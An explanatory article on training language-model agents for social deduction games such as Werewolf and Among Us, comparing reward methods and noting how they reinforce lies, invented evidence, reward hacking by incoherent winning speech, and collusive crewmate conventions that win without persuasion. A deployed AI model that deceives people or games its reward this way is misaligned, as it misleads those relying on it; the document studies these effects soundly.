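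The second step treats each group as a single move. What a player says on a given day becomes a choice among, say, three numbered strategies, while votes and night actions stay as they were. The game is now small enough for counterfactual regret minimization, a method developed for games with hidden information and used to build strong poker programs. For each situation, the algorithm keeps a running total of how much better the player would have done with a particular strategy than with its current mix, which is called the strategy's regret. The next mix gives each strategy a probability in proportion to its regret, or zero if the regret is negative. If a werewolf's three strategies have regrets of 6, 3 and −2, it will use them with probabilities of two-thirds, one-third and zero.

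The real game has too many situations to store regrets in a table, so a neural network estimates the regrets. The method is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss. Werewolf has seven players who cannot freely share information with their allies, so the guarantee does not apply, but the method is still a reasonable heuristic.

The third step uses direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the language model to speak in line with the improved mix. DPO takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. The pairs come from the three candidate speeches in each turn, and the regrets of their groups determine which speech is preferred. According to the paper, speeches with lower regret are preferred, but its own formula implies the opposite, so this is probably a slip in the wording.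 The retrained model then plays another 1,000 games, ideally producing new kinds of speech, and the cycle starts again.

In the five-move game, the agent found the equilibrium in the third cycle, once its suggestions covered all five moves. In Werewolf, every agent in the table below played 100 games on each side against the agent from the third cycle.

| Agent | Majority side | Werewolves |
|---|---|---|
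| Prompted to reason and then act | 16% | 58% |
| Prompted to consider the other players' perspectives | 16% | 60% |
| Policy choosing among 13 fixed actions | 21% | 66% |
| Small network choosing among three suggestions | 25% | 69% |
| Latent space policy optimization, first cycle | 18% | 54% |
| Latent space policy optimization, second cycle | 23% | 63% |
| Latent space policy optimization, third cycle | 27% | 73% |

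The agent improves substantially on both sides from the first cycle to the third. But the final agent leads the earlier design by only 2 points on the majority side and 4 as werewolves, and the uncertainty on these figures is around 10 points. The last row again shows an agent playing against itself, so its two figures must add up to 100. *CaM-Wolf*, a Werewolf system from 2026, uses both designs as baselines, with the newer one retrained on a larger model.

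Better talk again explains only part of the improvement. Before each vote, the researchers asked the agents to predict everyone's role. Between the first and third cycles, accuracy rose from 74 to 83 percent for werewolves and from 60 to 73 percent for the majority side. Werewolves got much better at spotting the doctor, which helps them choose whom to kill. The majority side improved against the strongest werewolves available, so training on both roles improved the agents' listening as well as their speaking.

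The groups make the agent's strategies unusually easy to inspect. In the later cycles, the seer's speeches included direct accusations after it had found a werewolf, and others that hid its role while steering suspicion away from players it had cleared. By the third cycle, it was also asking all the villagers to vote against one suspect. Werewolf speeches are grouped separately, so a group of them claiming the seer role would contain only lies, and the probability the policy assigns to that group would show how often it chooses that lie.

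Other kinds of deception are harder to identify from the clusters. The clustering groups speeches with similar meanings, whether or not they are true. Farah's accusation of Carla, which is based on a true fact about who spoke first, could be grouped with an accusation based on an invented one. With at most five groups for werewolves, a shift from outright lies to misleading truths might not show up.

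### Grading one statement at a time

DPO needs at least two responses to the same situation. A long game with nine players rarely produces the same situation twice, and one speech can take the discussion in many directions. In *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore grade each action separately as desirable or unacceptable. They train the language model itself on these grades, so no separate network chooses between suggestions.

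Their version of Werewolf has three werewolves, three ordinary villagers, a seer, a guard who protects one player each night, and a witch with two potions. She can use each potion once, one to save the werewolves' victim and the other to kill a player of her choice.

Before receiving any feedback on its own play, the model learned to imitate skilled human players, including how they deceive. Seventeen experienced players recorded 331 games and wrote down the reasoning behind their decisions. The researchers added explanations of Werewolf jargon and strategy guides, which included tips on how a werewolf can impersonate the seer.

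It also learned to write a short plan before each speech, listing the role it wants to present, a label for every other player and the player it wants voted out. A werewolf about to pose as the seer writes "Seer" in the first field. Comparing that field with the speaker's real role, before and after training, would give a direct count of one common kind of falsification, though it would miss werewolves who truthfully avoid the subject.

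The imitating model then played in a mixed group that included GPT-4o and other fine-tuned models, with roles assigned at random. From these games the researchers took 12,000 desirable actions and 8,000 unacceptable ones. They graded votes and night actions by fixed rules. For example, they counted it as desirable for the witch to poison a werewolf and unacceptable for a villager to help vote out another villager. They graded speeches mainly by the vote that followed. A werewolf's speech was desirable if the players didn't vote the speaker out, and unacceptable if they did or if more than half of the villagers voted to remove the speaker. A villager's speech was also unacceptable if the players then voted that villager out.

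These rules would grade the first morning of the example game as follows.

| Speaker | Speech | What happened in the vote | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben, werewolf | Falsely claims to be the seer | Survives | Desirable |
| Farah, werewolf | Frames Carla | Survives | Desirable |
| Carla, seer | Truthfully accuses Ben | Voted out | Unacceptable |
| Emil, villager | Wrongly accuses Carla | Gets no votes | Desirable |

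Two lies pass, and the only truthful accusation fails. The grades measure whether the other players believed the speaker. This resembles an influence reward, except that nobody checks how the vote would have gone without the speech. Emil's case shows why it helps to grade actions separately. His speech passes, but his vote against Carla is unacceptable because it helped remove a fellow villager.

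GPT-4o also checks whether a speech contradicts the observable facts of the game or the speaker's own words. This should weed out confused statements, but it also weeds out clumsy lies. If Farah said that Ana was still alive, for example, her speech would fail the check. Ben's claim to be the seer contradicts nothing that the players can observe, so the check gives no reason to reject it. Together, the two tests favor lies that listeners believe and cannot disprove.

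Training uses Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which borrows its name and its treatment of gains and losses from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. For a given speech, let *r* be the logarithm of how many times likelier the speech has become than under the model before this stage, and let *z* be the model's average drift from that starting point. The training program tries to reduce

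$$0.7\,[1-\sigma(\beta(r-z))] \quad \text{for a desirable speech}$$

$$1.0\,[1-\sigma(\beta(z-r))] \quad \text{for an unacceptable one}$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how sharply the loss responds. In plain words, the model should make desirable speeches likelier and unacceptable ones less likely, and only changes that stand out from its general drift count. With β at 1 and no drift, the loss for a desirable speech starts at 0.35. It falls to 0.23 when the speech becomes twice as likely and to 0.14 when it becomes four times as likely, so each further doubling gains less. The weights of 0.7 and 1.0 roughly cancel out the difference in numbers between the two kinds of example.

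### What grading changed

The largest model, with 72 billion parameters, won 65 percent of its games against GPT-4o, 62 percent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 58 percent against the version trained only by imitation. Each figure covers 100 games, half on each side. It won 51 percent against an imitation model one-fifth its size. Ye and colleagues report an average of 61 percent, which includes an 88 percent win rate against the weak GPT-4o mini and an automatic 50 percent against itself. The 72-billion-parameter imitation model averaged 55 percent.

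The model also played 20 games against teams of people who had each played more than 1,000 games of Werewolf. It won seven out of ten as the werewolves and five out of ten as the majority side. A team with an even chance in every game would win at least seven out of ten about 17 percent of the time, so the model may have been no better than its opponents. In another 30 games that mixed people and models, it won about 62 percent, while the people won an average of 54 percent.

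Players in these games guessed whether each of the others was human. They were right about the trained model 48.9 percent of the time, compared with 76.6 percent for GPT-4o. Imitation had already lowered the figure to 53.0 percent, so most of the model's human-like style came from copying people. Passing for human may help a werewolf avoid attention, but it is a different skill from hiding which side one is on.

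Opponents' behavior is a more direct measure of deceptive skill. The researchers ran 50 games in which GPT-4o played the majority side against the model as werewolves, before and after KTO training.

| What the GPT-4o players did | Against imitation werewolves | Against KTO werewolves |
|---|---|---|
| Witch poisoned one of her own side | 32.0% | 48.0% |
| Guard protected a werewolf | 33.6% | 34.7% |
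| Seer checked a werewolf | 60.4% | 57.4% |
| Players abstained from voting | 2.2% | 4.6% |

All four figures changed in the werewolves' favour. Only the witch's mistakes changed much, a difference of about eight games in 50. This is modest evidence that the werewolves became better at deceiving one opponent, which also took part in the training games. It doesn't show whether they lied more often.

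The majority side improved more clearly. Against GPT-4o werewolves, the share of its votes that went to a werewolf rose from 66 to 73 percent, and the witch's rate of correct poisonings rose from 48 to 72 percent. Part of the improvement is general skill, and part comes from following the grading rules. The rules always count saving the first night's victim as desirable, and after training the witch did so every time, up from 58 percent. On records of human games, the trained model was no better than the imitation model at identifying werewolves.

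Opponents can exploit such a fixed habit. In one published game, the human werewolves attacked their own teammate on the first night, and the model's witch saved that player. The next morning the rescued werewolf claimed to be the seer, the witch backed the claim, and the players voted out the real seer by six votes to three. Three of the six votes came from the model's own players, who realized their mistake the next day and still won. The real seer had weakened its own case by telling the others that it had checked player 9, when according to the game log it had checked player 8. That false statement looks like confusion, since a seer gains nothing from it.

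In tests with a smaller model of 14 billion parameters, Ye and colleagues replaced the mixed group with self-play, keeping the number of graded actions the same. The self-play version won 62 percent of games against the imitation model it had practiced with, but only 44 percent against GPT-4o. The version trained in the mixed group won 52 percent against the imitation model and 63 percent against GPT-4o. The self-play version had evidently learned, in part, how to beat one familiar opponent. Xu and colleagues had seen a smaller effect with their network, whose win rate was 4 points lower on each side when it trained by self-play instead of with a population.

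The grading rules mattered even more. In another test, the researchers graded every action by the winning side as desirable and every action by the losing side as unacceptable. The resulting model averaged 46 percent, compared with 55 percent for the model trained on separately graded actions and 50 percent for the imitation model. Grading by outcome was therefore worse than not grading, probably because of the credit assignment problem. But these grades came from a fixed collection of games, and a policy that keeps playing and receiving new rewards can average out wrongly graded actions over many more games.

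## Training on wins and losses alone

A policy can learn from wins and losses alone by playing the same situation several times and comparing the results. GRPO is based on this comparison.

### Eight plays of one deal

A deal fixes who sits where and who has which role. Suppose a policy plays Ben, one of the two werewolves in the example game, eight times from the same deal. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the eight games go differently. Ben's side wins three and loses five. If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, the average reward is −0.25. For each game, GRPO calculates

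$$A = \frac{R - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where *R* is the game's reward, μ is the average and σ is the standard deviation, here about 0.97. The result, *A*, is the advantage. It is about +1.29 for each win and −0.77 for each loss.

The training program gives this number to every turn Ben took in the game, including speeches, votes and kills. It then makes turns with a positive advantage more likely and turns with a negative one less likely. The calculation doesn't depend on whether a statement is true. If Ben falsely claimed to be the seer and also made a true remark about who died, both turns get +1.29 if his side won and −0.77 if it lost.

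Whether training reinforces the lie therefore depends on how often it appears in wins. Suppose Ben claimed to be the seer in four of the eight games and won two of them, then kept quiet in the other four and won one. The claims average +0.26 and the silences −0.26, so the update favors the lie. But if Ben had won one fewer of the games in which he lied, the two choices would have come out equal.

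This kind of luck averages out slowly. If a lie raises the chance of winning from 35 to 40 percent, it takes about 750 games with the lie and 750 without it before the difference is twice its standard error.

Dividing by the standard deviation means that rewards of 1 for a win and 0 for a loss give the same advantages as +1 and −1. It also makes rare wins count for more. A single win in eight games gets an advantage of +2.65, while each of the seven losses gets −0.38. If the policy wins or loses all eight games, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that deal.

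### Sharing out the credit

The obvious weakness of this method seems to be that it gives every turn the same credit. In some games, a program can calculate how much each move improves or worsens the position. *CAST* (2026) uses a solver to do this for the puzzles *Sokoban*, *Minesweeper* and *Rush Hour*. A model that learned from this information matched the best performance of a standard reinforcement-learning baseline in about half as many training steps. Werewolf has no such solver, because the value of Farah's accusation depends on how Emil reacts to it.

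Cruder ways of picking out the important turns can backfire. In *Coverage, Not Targeting*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to handle retail requests with software tools, such as exchanging an item in an order. They updated the model once from a batch of attempts, dividing the credit in different ways.

| How the attempts earned credit | Average score on held-out tasks |
|---|---|
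| No training | 0.522 |
| Complete success or failure, same credit for every turn | 0.484 |
| Partial progress, same credit for every turn | 0.563 |
| Partial progress, credit only for turns that visibly made progress | 0.510 |
| Partial progress, credit for random turns | 0.513 |

Each average covers only four or five runs, but rewarding complete success made the model worse, and concentrating the credit removed the benefit of rewarding partial progress. Zhou and colleagues explain that an exchange takes five to eight tool calls, and usually only the last one changes the order database. Crediting visible progress therefore gives no credit to the lookups that made the exchange possible.

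Werewolf has similar chains. Emil may vote with Ben on the second day because of something Ben said on the first, and a rule that credits only the last speech before the vote would not reward that earlier remark. But an exchange needs every lookup, whereas a winning werewolf may have said many things that made no difference or even hurt its chances, and equal credit reinforces those too.

Agents sometimes win mostly because other players make errors. *MINDGAMES* (2026) reports on a competition between language-model agents that included a six-player Mafia game. The winner among the smaller systems made errors in 4 of its 130 games in the final stage, while other players made errors in 129 of them. In 61 games, another player's error ended the game early. A policy trained against such players would often get full reward for whatever it had said before they failed.

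### Six games with unsteady results

Zhang and colleagues tried outcome rewards on six games: Werewolf, One Night Werewolf, Avalon, Secret Hitler, Spyfall and Deception: Murder in Hong Kong. In Secret Hitler, players elect governments that pass policies. In Spyfall, a spy must hide that they don't know a location that the other players know. In Deception, players use clues to find a culprit. The policy played one seat, in a role that varied from game to game, and fixed models without this training played the other seats. A win was worth 1 and anything else 0, so the average reward is the share of games won.

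| Game | Average reward during training |
|---|---|
| Werewolf | Peaked near 0.88 and ended near 0.38 |
| One Night Werewolf | Averaged 0.52 and ended close to where it began |
| Avalon | Began near 0.23, ended near 0.39 and averaged 0.25 |
| Secret Hitler | Averaged 0.61 and ended near 0.63 |
| Spyfall | Averaged 0.40 and ended near 0.50 |
| Deception | Peaked near 0.75 and ended near 0.50 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on wins and losses alone does not reliably teach a model social deduction. Even in Avalon, where the reward rose, it averaged 0.25, so the policy spent most of training barely above its starting level.

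These figures come from the training games, not a separate test, so some of the instability may be noise. The peaks and end points of 0.88, 0.75, 0.63, 0.50 and 0.38 are all close to multiples of one-eighth, as averages over eight games would be, though this could be a coincidence. If each point does represent eight games, a policy with an even chance in every game would win at least seven about once in 28 steps without learning anything. The varying roles add to the noise, because the policy will seem to improve whenever it draws the stronger side more often.

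In another set of Avalon runs, the policy kept the same role throughout. Only the Assassin improved clearly and steadily. Results for Merlin, the Servant (an ordinary good player) and the Minion (an ordinary evil player) remained much noisier.

Credit assignment is unusually easy for the Assassin because, when the evil side has failed to win through the missions, the result depends directly on the Assassin's final decision. If three players could be Merlin, an Assassin who guesses at random wins one time in three, while one who has worked out who Merlin is always wins. For a Servant or a Minion, the result depends on many proposals, votes and conversations, most of which also involve other players' choices.

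The Assassin's messages also became much shorter. During missions and votes it often agreed briefly and left its real decision for the end of the game. Brief agreement can help an evil player stay unnoticed, but the policy seems to have won more because it read the other players better, not because it lied better.

### Imitation first, then outcomes

He and colleagues got much better results with a reward that also depended almost entirely on winning. They trained one policy on Undercover, Insider and a six-player version of Werewolf at the same time. In Undercover, four players describe a secret word they share, while two hidden players have a related word, such as "lawn mower" instead of "vacuum cleaner". In Insider, players ask yes-or-no questions to find a secret word that one of them already knows, and then try to identify that player.

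They kept three other games for testing: Resistance, Spyfall and Chameleon. In Chameleon, every player gives a one-word clue about a secret word, and the hidden player has to bluff without knowing the word.

The policy first imitated winning turns from GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B. It then trained with GRPO from a single seat, with frozen copies of the imitation model as its teammates and Gemma-3-27B playing the other side. Each update used equal numbers of deals from the three games. Besides the win or loss, the reward included only a penalty for answers that the game program could not parse.

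In the test, the policy played every seat on its team against Gemma-3-27B. The researchers used the same 720 deals each time, half from the training games and half from held-out games, with each side equally represented.

| Model | Win rate on training games | Win rate on held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, untrained | 29% | 20% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, imitation | 49% | 33% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, imitation and GRPO | 81% | 37% |
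| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 33% | 39% |
| Qwen3-4B with a strategy playbook | 42% | 43% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 57% | 40% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation and GRPO | 81% | 54% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 42% | 46% |
| Qwen3-32B, imitation | 61% | 48% |
| Qwen3-32B, imitation and GRPO | 82% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 58% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64% | 56% |

On the training games, models of all three sizes ended up well ahead of GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini, whose play they had imitated. They learned something about beating Gemma-3-27B from the reward that they had not learned from the examples. On the held-out games, none of them clearly beat those two models, and the smallest gained only 4 points from GRPO.

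Much of the improvement on the majority side came from coordination. In the training games, the share of the 4-billion-parameter policy's votes that went against a hidden player rose from 63 to 82 percent. In Werewolf, the seer announced the result of a check in 63 percent of speeches, up from 35 percent. The villagers all voted for the same werewolf on the first day in 37 of 60 games, up from 15 before GRPO, and won 36 of those 37.

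The agents sometimes coordinated by copying each other's speeches. In one game, the seer says that two players are pushing for Shirley to be targeted and that this seems suspicious. The other three villagers repeat this word for word, including Shirley, who refers to herself by name. All four then vote out a werewolf. Near-copies of earlier speeches rose from 19 to 43 percent of all speeches. This may be partly because a villager who repeats the seer's entire speech in a winning game gets as much credit for the useless parts as for the useful ones.

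The hidden side's win rate against Gemma-3-27B also rose, from 52 to 74 percent over all six games, but it did not improve against a model that had not taken part in training.

Other runs reproduced the gain on the training games. A second run of the same recipe reached 81 percent, and ten lighter runs, with half as many games per update, averaged 75 percent. The gain on the held-out games is less certain. The researchers reported the version saved after 180 updates because it did best on the held-out games, so its 54 percent is probably an overestimate. The second run reached 51 percent after 60 updates but had fallen to 38 percent after 180, slightly below the imitation model. The ten lighter runs ended at an average of 46 percent, and all ten finished above the imitation model's 40 percent, so the policies did learn something that works in other games. But a typical gain seems closer to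 6 points than to the main run's 15.

### One seat, one team or the whole table

He and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter model by having it play every seat on one team and, in self-play, every seat on both teams. Playing more seats gives the policy more control over the result. If it plays only Emil, his side may lose because of something Dev did. If it plays the whole majority side, it makes all of that side's mistakes itself, and training can correct them. But a single win or loss then has to serve as feedback for many more turns.

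In self-play, the program calculates advantages separately for each team. If the hidden side wins three of eight games, its turns get +1.29 in the games it won and −0.77 in the games it lost. The majority side's turns get +0.77 in its five wins and −1.29 in its three losses. One team wins nearly every game, so the program almost always reinforces the winning team's turns, even when both teams played badly.

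All three methods reached about 68 percent on the training games within 60 updates. After that they diverged.

| Seats the policy played in training | Training games | Held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| One seat, after 180 updates | 81% | 54% |
| One whole team, after 120 updates on held-out games and 180 on training games | 80% | 47% |
| Both teams, after 40 updates | 69% | 43% |

Self-play collapsed near update 90, when the model began to write until it reached the length limit. Restarting did not help. None of the twelve single-seat runs collapsed this way.

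He and colleagues conclude that training from one seat works best. Their evidence supports this for stability, since self-play failed and single-seat training did not, but it is much weaker for performance on new games. The 54 percent is the peak of the best single-seat run, while the ten lighter single-seat runs averaged 45 percent after 180 updates. Training a whole team gave 47 percent, well within the range of the single-seat results.

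Competitors in *MINDGAMES* had similar trouble with self-play. One team abandoned it because the policy got worse as its opponents kept changing. Another used GRPO with rewards of 1, 0 and −1 after two stages of imitation, and drew its opponents from different stages of training. It reported that the policy overfitted when trained against one opponent, but that training became unstable with several. That team also left Mafia out of its own tests because the results of six-player games were too random.

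### When more winning means worse play

In the main run by He and colleagues, another 60 updates raised the win rate on the training games from 81 to 86 percent but lowered it on the held-out games from 54 to 45 percent. This is overfitting, in which further training improves a model's performance on its training tasks but makes it worse on tasks it didn't train on.

Most of the decline came in hidden roles. The Resistance spies won 52 of their 60 games after 180 updates but only 27 after 240. Spies win by sabotaging missions, but the share of their missions that they sabotaged fell from nearly all to 60 percent. In Chameleon, a hidden player who gets caught can still win by naming the secret word, and the policy's success rate at this fell from 92 to 37 percent. In one game, it correctly guessed "rabbit" after 180 updates. Given the same deal after 240, it said that it needed to eat some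 cheese and then guessed "moo", the clue it had given earlier.

There was little sign of this in the training games. The policy's win rate in those games was still rising, although its speeches had become more formulaic. The share of speeches that reused a sentence pattern from another deal, such as "I'm leaning toward" followed by a name, had doubled from 9 to 18 percent.

No fixed number of updates is safe. The second run had lost its gains on the held-out games by update 180, while the lighter runs still had theirs at update 240. The lighter runs had played fewer games by then, but this doesn't explain why the first two runs differed. Researchers who want a policy that plays well in general have to test it on other games during training.

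### Winners who talk nonsense

*One Model, All Roles* takes self-play furthest by having a single Qwen3-4B model control every player in every Werewolf game. Players on the winning team get a reward of 1, and the losers get 0. A player eliminated early gets only 75 percent of the reward, so a werewolf benefits from surviving even when its team would have won anyway.

This design rules out GRPO's usual comparison between separate plays of the same deal, because the model's parallel attempts are now the players in one game. If the werewolves won, the difference between Ben's and Carla's results would mostly reflect that Ben was a werewolf, not how well he played.

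The researchers therefore used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that trains a second model, the critic, to predict the reward. Suppose the critic estimates Ben's chance of winning at 0.4 before he claims to be the seer and 0.6 afterward. In simplified terms, the claim's credit is the increase, 0.2. The researchers calculate credit for each turn and then divide it among the words in that turn, because calculating it word by word through a whole game was unstable. The critic could in principle solve credit assignment, but only if it can estimate from a transcript who is likely to win.

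The main difficulty was reward hacking, which means earning reward without doing what the researchers intended. Every game has a winning side, however badly everyone plays, so if both sides talk nonsense, the winners' nonsense still gets a reward of 1. The smaller models often repeated the game's instructions or mixed several languages, and rewarding wins did nothing to discourage this.

Without three precautions, training easily broke down and produced little of value. First, the model began by imitating experienced human players. Second, during training, GPT-5 checked whether each speech sounded natural for a player, contained some reasoning, had the right format and avoided common failures such as repeated instructions. A speech that failed got no positive credit, even in a winning game. Third, the researchers stopped training if too many speeches failed or if the model's word choices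 became steadily more random.

The werewolves' higher win rate after training therefore came from rewarding wins and filtering the speeches. Like the KL penalty, the filter keeps the language normal but doesn't discourage lying. Ben's claim to be the seer would pass because it is natural, reasoned and properly formatted.

### Do outcomes suffice?

He et al. say that wins and losses provide enough signal to train social play, while Zhang et al. say that this signal is not reliably enough. Both used GRPO and trained agents to play Werewolf from a single seat, so the number of seats can't explain the disagreement.

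The choice of opponent probably doesn't explain it either. The model that He and colleagues trained through self-play reached 69 percent against Gemma-3-27B without having faced it in training. The early gains therefore don't require a strong, fixed opponent, though one may have helped keep longer runs stable.

The warm start, an imitation stage before reinforcement learning, is a more likely cause. Zhang and colleagues describe no such stage. Imitation more likely helps by reducing randomness in the results than by producing some wins. It cut incoherent speech from 17 to 5 percent and raised the majority side's votes against hidden players in the training games from 41 to 63 percent. The untrained Qwen3-4B already won a third of its training games, and at that rate 96 percent of groups of eight would contain both a win and a loss if all deals were equally hard.

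The other players matter for the same reason. In *SocialGym*, the collection that supplied the six games, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) found that in most hidden-role games the smallest models were not reliably better than chance at voting for hidden opponents. If the other players vote almost at random, neither a good argument nor a good lie has much effect on who wins, so an outcome reward has little to reinforce. He and colleagues paired their policy with teammates that had also been through the imitation stage, while Zhang and colleagues had theirs play among models that had no training in the games.

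Repeating the same deal may also have helped. The eight plays that He and colleagues compared had identical roles, so differences in the result came from what the players did and from chance. Zhang and colleagues compared plays from "the same or comparable" conditions. If a group mixes roles, GRPO can reward the policy for the role it was dealt instead of for how it played. Suppose the policy is a werewolf in four plays and a villager in four, and werewolves win 70 percent of the time and villagers 30 percent. The werewolf turns then get an average advantage of about +0.4 and the villager turns about −0.4, whatever the policy said in them. It is unclear from Zhang and colleagues' description whether their groups mixed roles.

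Finally, the two studies measured different things. He and colleagues tested saved versions of their policy on 720 fixed deals. Zhang and colleagues reported rewards during training, which could fluctuate widely even if the policy was slowly improving. The results from Zhang and colleagues are therefore good evidence that outcome training is noisy, but weaker evidence that it fails.

*One Model, All Roles* also suggests that the warm start matters, although it credits the imitation stage, the filter and early stopping together. Outcome rewards seem able to improve a model that already plays coherently, at least when it practices on the same deals many times. It is still unclear whether they can also turn an untrained model into a competent player. Running He and colleagues' method once without the imitation stage and once without repeated deals would show how much each contributes.

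## Rewarding messages for their effect on other players

A policy trained only on wins and losses may need hundreds of games to learn which lies are useful. An influence reward gives feedback on each message as soon as other players react to it in their beliefs, replies or votes.

### Beliefs about the imposter

Sarkar and colleagues trained crewmates in games of Among Us with four crewmates and one imposter. In each discussion, every living player sends two messages of at most 20 tokens (word fragments). Before the discussion and after every message, the game program prompts each living crewmate to say whom they would vote for, and records the probability the model assigns to each player. The answers don't affect the game, but training uses them in two ways.

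The listening loss teaches crewmates to identify the imposter:

$$L = -\log \pi(q \mid \tau)$$

Here *q* is a vote for the real imposter and τ is everything the crewmate has seen and heard so far. If the probability a crewmate gives the imposter rises from 0.25 to 0.60, the loss falls from 1.39 to 0.51. Because the program records who the imposter is, training can lower this loss directly, without trial and error.

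The speaking reward is an influence reward. It compares the crewmates' summed belief in the true imposter after a message, *B*<sub>t</sub>, with the same sum before it, *B*<sub>t′</sub>:

$$r = B_t - B_{t'}, \qquad B_t = \sum_k \pi^k(q \mid \tau^k_t)$$

Suppose three crewmates are alive and give the real imposter probabilities of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.25. One of them says she saw the imposter leave the room where the body lay, and the probabilities rise to 0.50, 0.60 and 0.40. The sum rises from 0.75 to 1.50, so she receives a reward of 0.75 for the message. Sarkar and colleagues give this reward the same weight as the reward of 1 for winning, so this one message counts about three-quarters as much as winning the game.

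Imposters get the same reward with its sign reversed. If the imposter answers and the sum drops from 1.50 to 0.90, the imposter gets a reward of 0.60. Unlike an outcome reward, the reversed speaking reward favors deceiving the crewmates even when this doesn't help the imposter win, because the imposter gains whenever the crewmates become less sure of the truth.

Over a discussion, the changes add up to the difference between the final sum and the first. The reward therefore divides the total shift among the speakers, but it credits each message only with the change right after it. If nobody believes a crewmate's observation until somebody else repeats it, the second speaker gets all the credit.

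### Most of the gain came from listening

The untrained model won less than 20 percent of its games as the crewmates, and so did a version more than four times its size. Reinforcement learning on game rewards alone helped a good deal, but the crewmates remained bad at finding the imposter. Even when training began from a model that could already find the imposter, the model soon lost this ability and voted for every player with equal probability.

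Adding the listening loss greatly raised the win rate. With the speaking reward added as well, the full method won twice as often as reinforcement learning alone. This doubling is the paper's main result, but Sarkar and colleagues say the speaking reward contributed relatively little to it. Crewmates trained only to act and listen already told each other whom they suspected, and better listening helped them use this information.

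The untrained model rambled and invented a wider story around the game, while the fully trained crewmates often named the imposter and reported what looked like observations. Naming a player generally made the others more likely to vote against that player.

When all the crewmates trained at once, they sometimes learned to win without persuading anyone. They sent blank messages so that only the imposter spoke, then voted out whoever had spoken. In another convention, they all waited in the starting room and voted out anyone who left. These conventions won nearly every game at first, but they would fail against an imposter who knew about them. Sarkar and colleagues prevented them by keeping one crewmate fixed, so that it could not learn the convention.

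Crewmates and imposters then trained in turn against earlier versions of each other. After a few rounds, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51 and 56 percent, depending on the run. The imposters had learned to answer an accusation by accusing another crewmate in the crewmates' own style. This sometimes worked, because crewmates who had not seen the murder tended to support whatever others claimed. Untrained imposters also made these counter-accusations to a lesser degree when they faced strong crewmates, probably by copying the messages before theirs. Training seems to have strengthened a tactic the model already had.

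### Invented evidence

The trained crewmates often made up evidence against the real imposter. In one published discussion, Yellow has found Purple's body in room (2,0). Green at first says it knows nothing. On its second turn, it says that the body is in room (1,0) and that Red killed Blue. Blue, who is alive, speaks next and says that Red is the imposter. The players vote out Red, who is the imposter.

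If Green's story made the others more suspicious of Red, Green earned as much reward for it as for a true eyewitness report with the same effect. The speaking reward depends on whether listeners move toward the right answer, not on whether the statements that moved them are true. The reward does discourage inventing evidence against an innocent player, since that would lower the crewmates' belief in the real imposter. But a crewmate usually has to guess who the imposter is, and a policy that has learned to invent evidence for its best guess will mislead its own side whenever the guess is wrong.

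It is less clear that Green was lying. The correct room and victim were in the text it had read, but a small model can lose track of such details. The reward is the same whether the model is confused or lying, so training can reinforce either just as easily. Sarkar and colleagues leave open whether larger models would also make unsupported statements.

A reward for changing beliefs can include a check on truth. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a cooperative task and reward a statement only if it is correct and the speaker has evidence for it. They also penalize fabrication. Among Us would allow a similar check on claims about who was where, because the game program records every move.

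Without such a check, much depends on how skeptical the listeners are. In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 40 language models the records of Werewolf games as seen by a player on the majority side. The models rated how suspicious two players were on a scale from −3 to 3, then reported how much one player's accusation of the other changed those ratings.

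| Who made the accusation | Change in suspicion of the accused | Change in suspicion of the accuser |
|---|---|---|
| Majority side, hinting at suspicion | +0.49 | −0.57 |
| Majority side, accusing directly | +0.98 | −0.51 |
| Werewolf, hinting at suspicion | +0.30 | −0.40 |
| Werewolf, accusing directly | +0.74 | −0.34 |

An influence reward would teach a werewolf to accuse people directly, because with listeners like these an accusation makes the target look guilty and the werewolf look more innocent. If the listener already trusted the accuser, a werewolf's accusation raised suspicion of the target by 0.96, about as much as an honest player's (0.94). If the listener already distrusted the werewolf, only the larger models resisted the accusation, and they became more suspicious of the werewolf instead. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because the models reported their own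 changes of mind after Yang and colleagues had reminded them of their earlier ratings.

### Writing for the next speaker

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *The Stackelberg Speaker*, reward a statement for what it makes the next player likely to say. (They are a different group from the Zhang and colleagues who trained on wins and losses alone.) The title refers to an economic model in which a leader moves first, knowing that a follower will see the move and respond. Here the leader is the current speaker and the follower is the next player.

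A large language model first drafts the statement. It also writes three replies that the speaker would like to hear from the next player and three that the speaker would not. A smaller model, the refiner, then rewrites the draft. Only the refiner is trained, and its reward for a rewrite *u* is

$$R(u) = \sum_{k=1}^{3}\log P(\text{wanted reply}_k \mid u) - \sum_{k=1}^{3}\log P(\text{unwanted reply}_k \mid u)$$

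The probabilities come from another language model, which stands in for the next player.

Suppose Farah is about to speak before Goran. She wants him to say that Carla is panicking, and she doesn't want him to say that Ben's story sounds false. If one rewrite of her draft makes each wanted reply twice as likely as another rewrite does, and each unwanted reply half as likely, its reward is higher by 6 × log 2, or about 4.2. GRPO compares eight rewrites of the same draft in this way. Training takes little compute because it doesn't require playing out the rest of the game, but the reward doesn't depend on the vote or the result.

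The Stackelberg team tested the refiner by adding it to an agent prompted to reason before acting. In mixed games, agents of six kinds filled the seats at random, with 500 matches for each game. In team games, every player on one side used the refiner and no one on the other side did, with 50 matches for each reported figure.

| Side | Mixed games, no refiner | Mixed games, refiner | Team games, no refiner | Team games, refiner |
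|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf, majority | 17.5% | 22.6% | 18% | 52% |
| Werewolf, werewolves | 79.0% | 82.1% | 80% | 88% |
| Avalon, good | 70.5% | 73.1% | 72% | 72% |
| Avalon, evil | 16.0% | 30.9% | 16% | 50% |
| One Night Werewolf, village | 56.1% | 61.7% | 56% | 76% |
| One Night Werewolf, werewolves | 40.0% | 39.6% | 40% | 46% |

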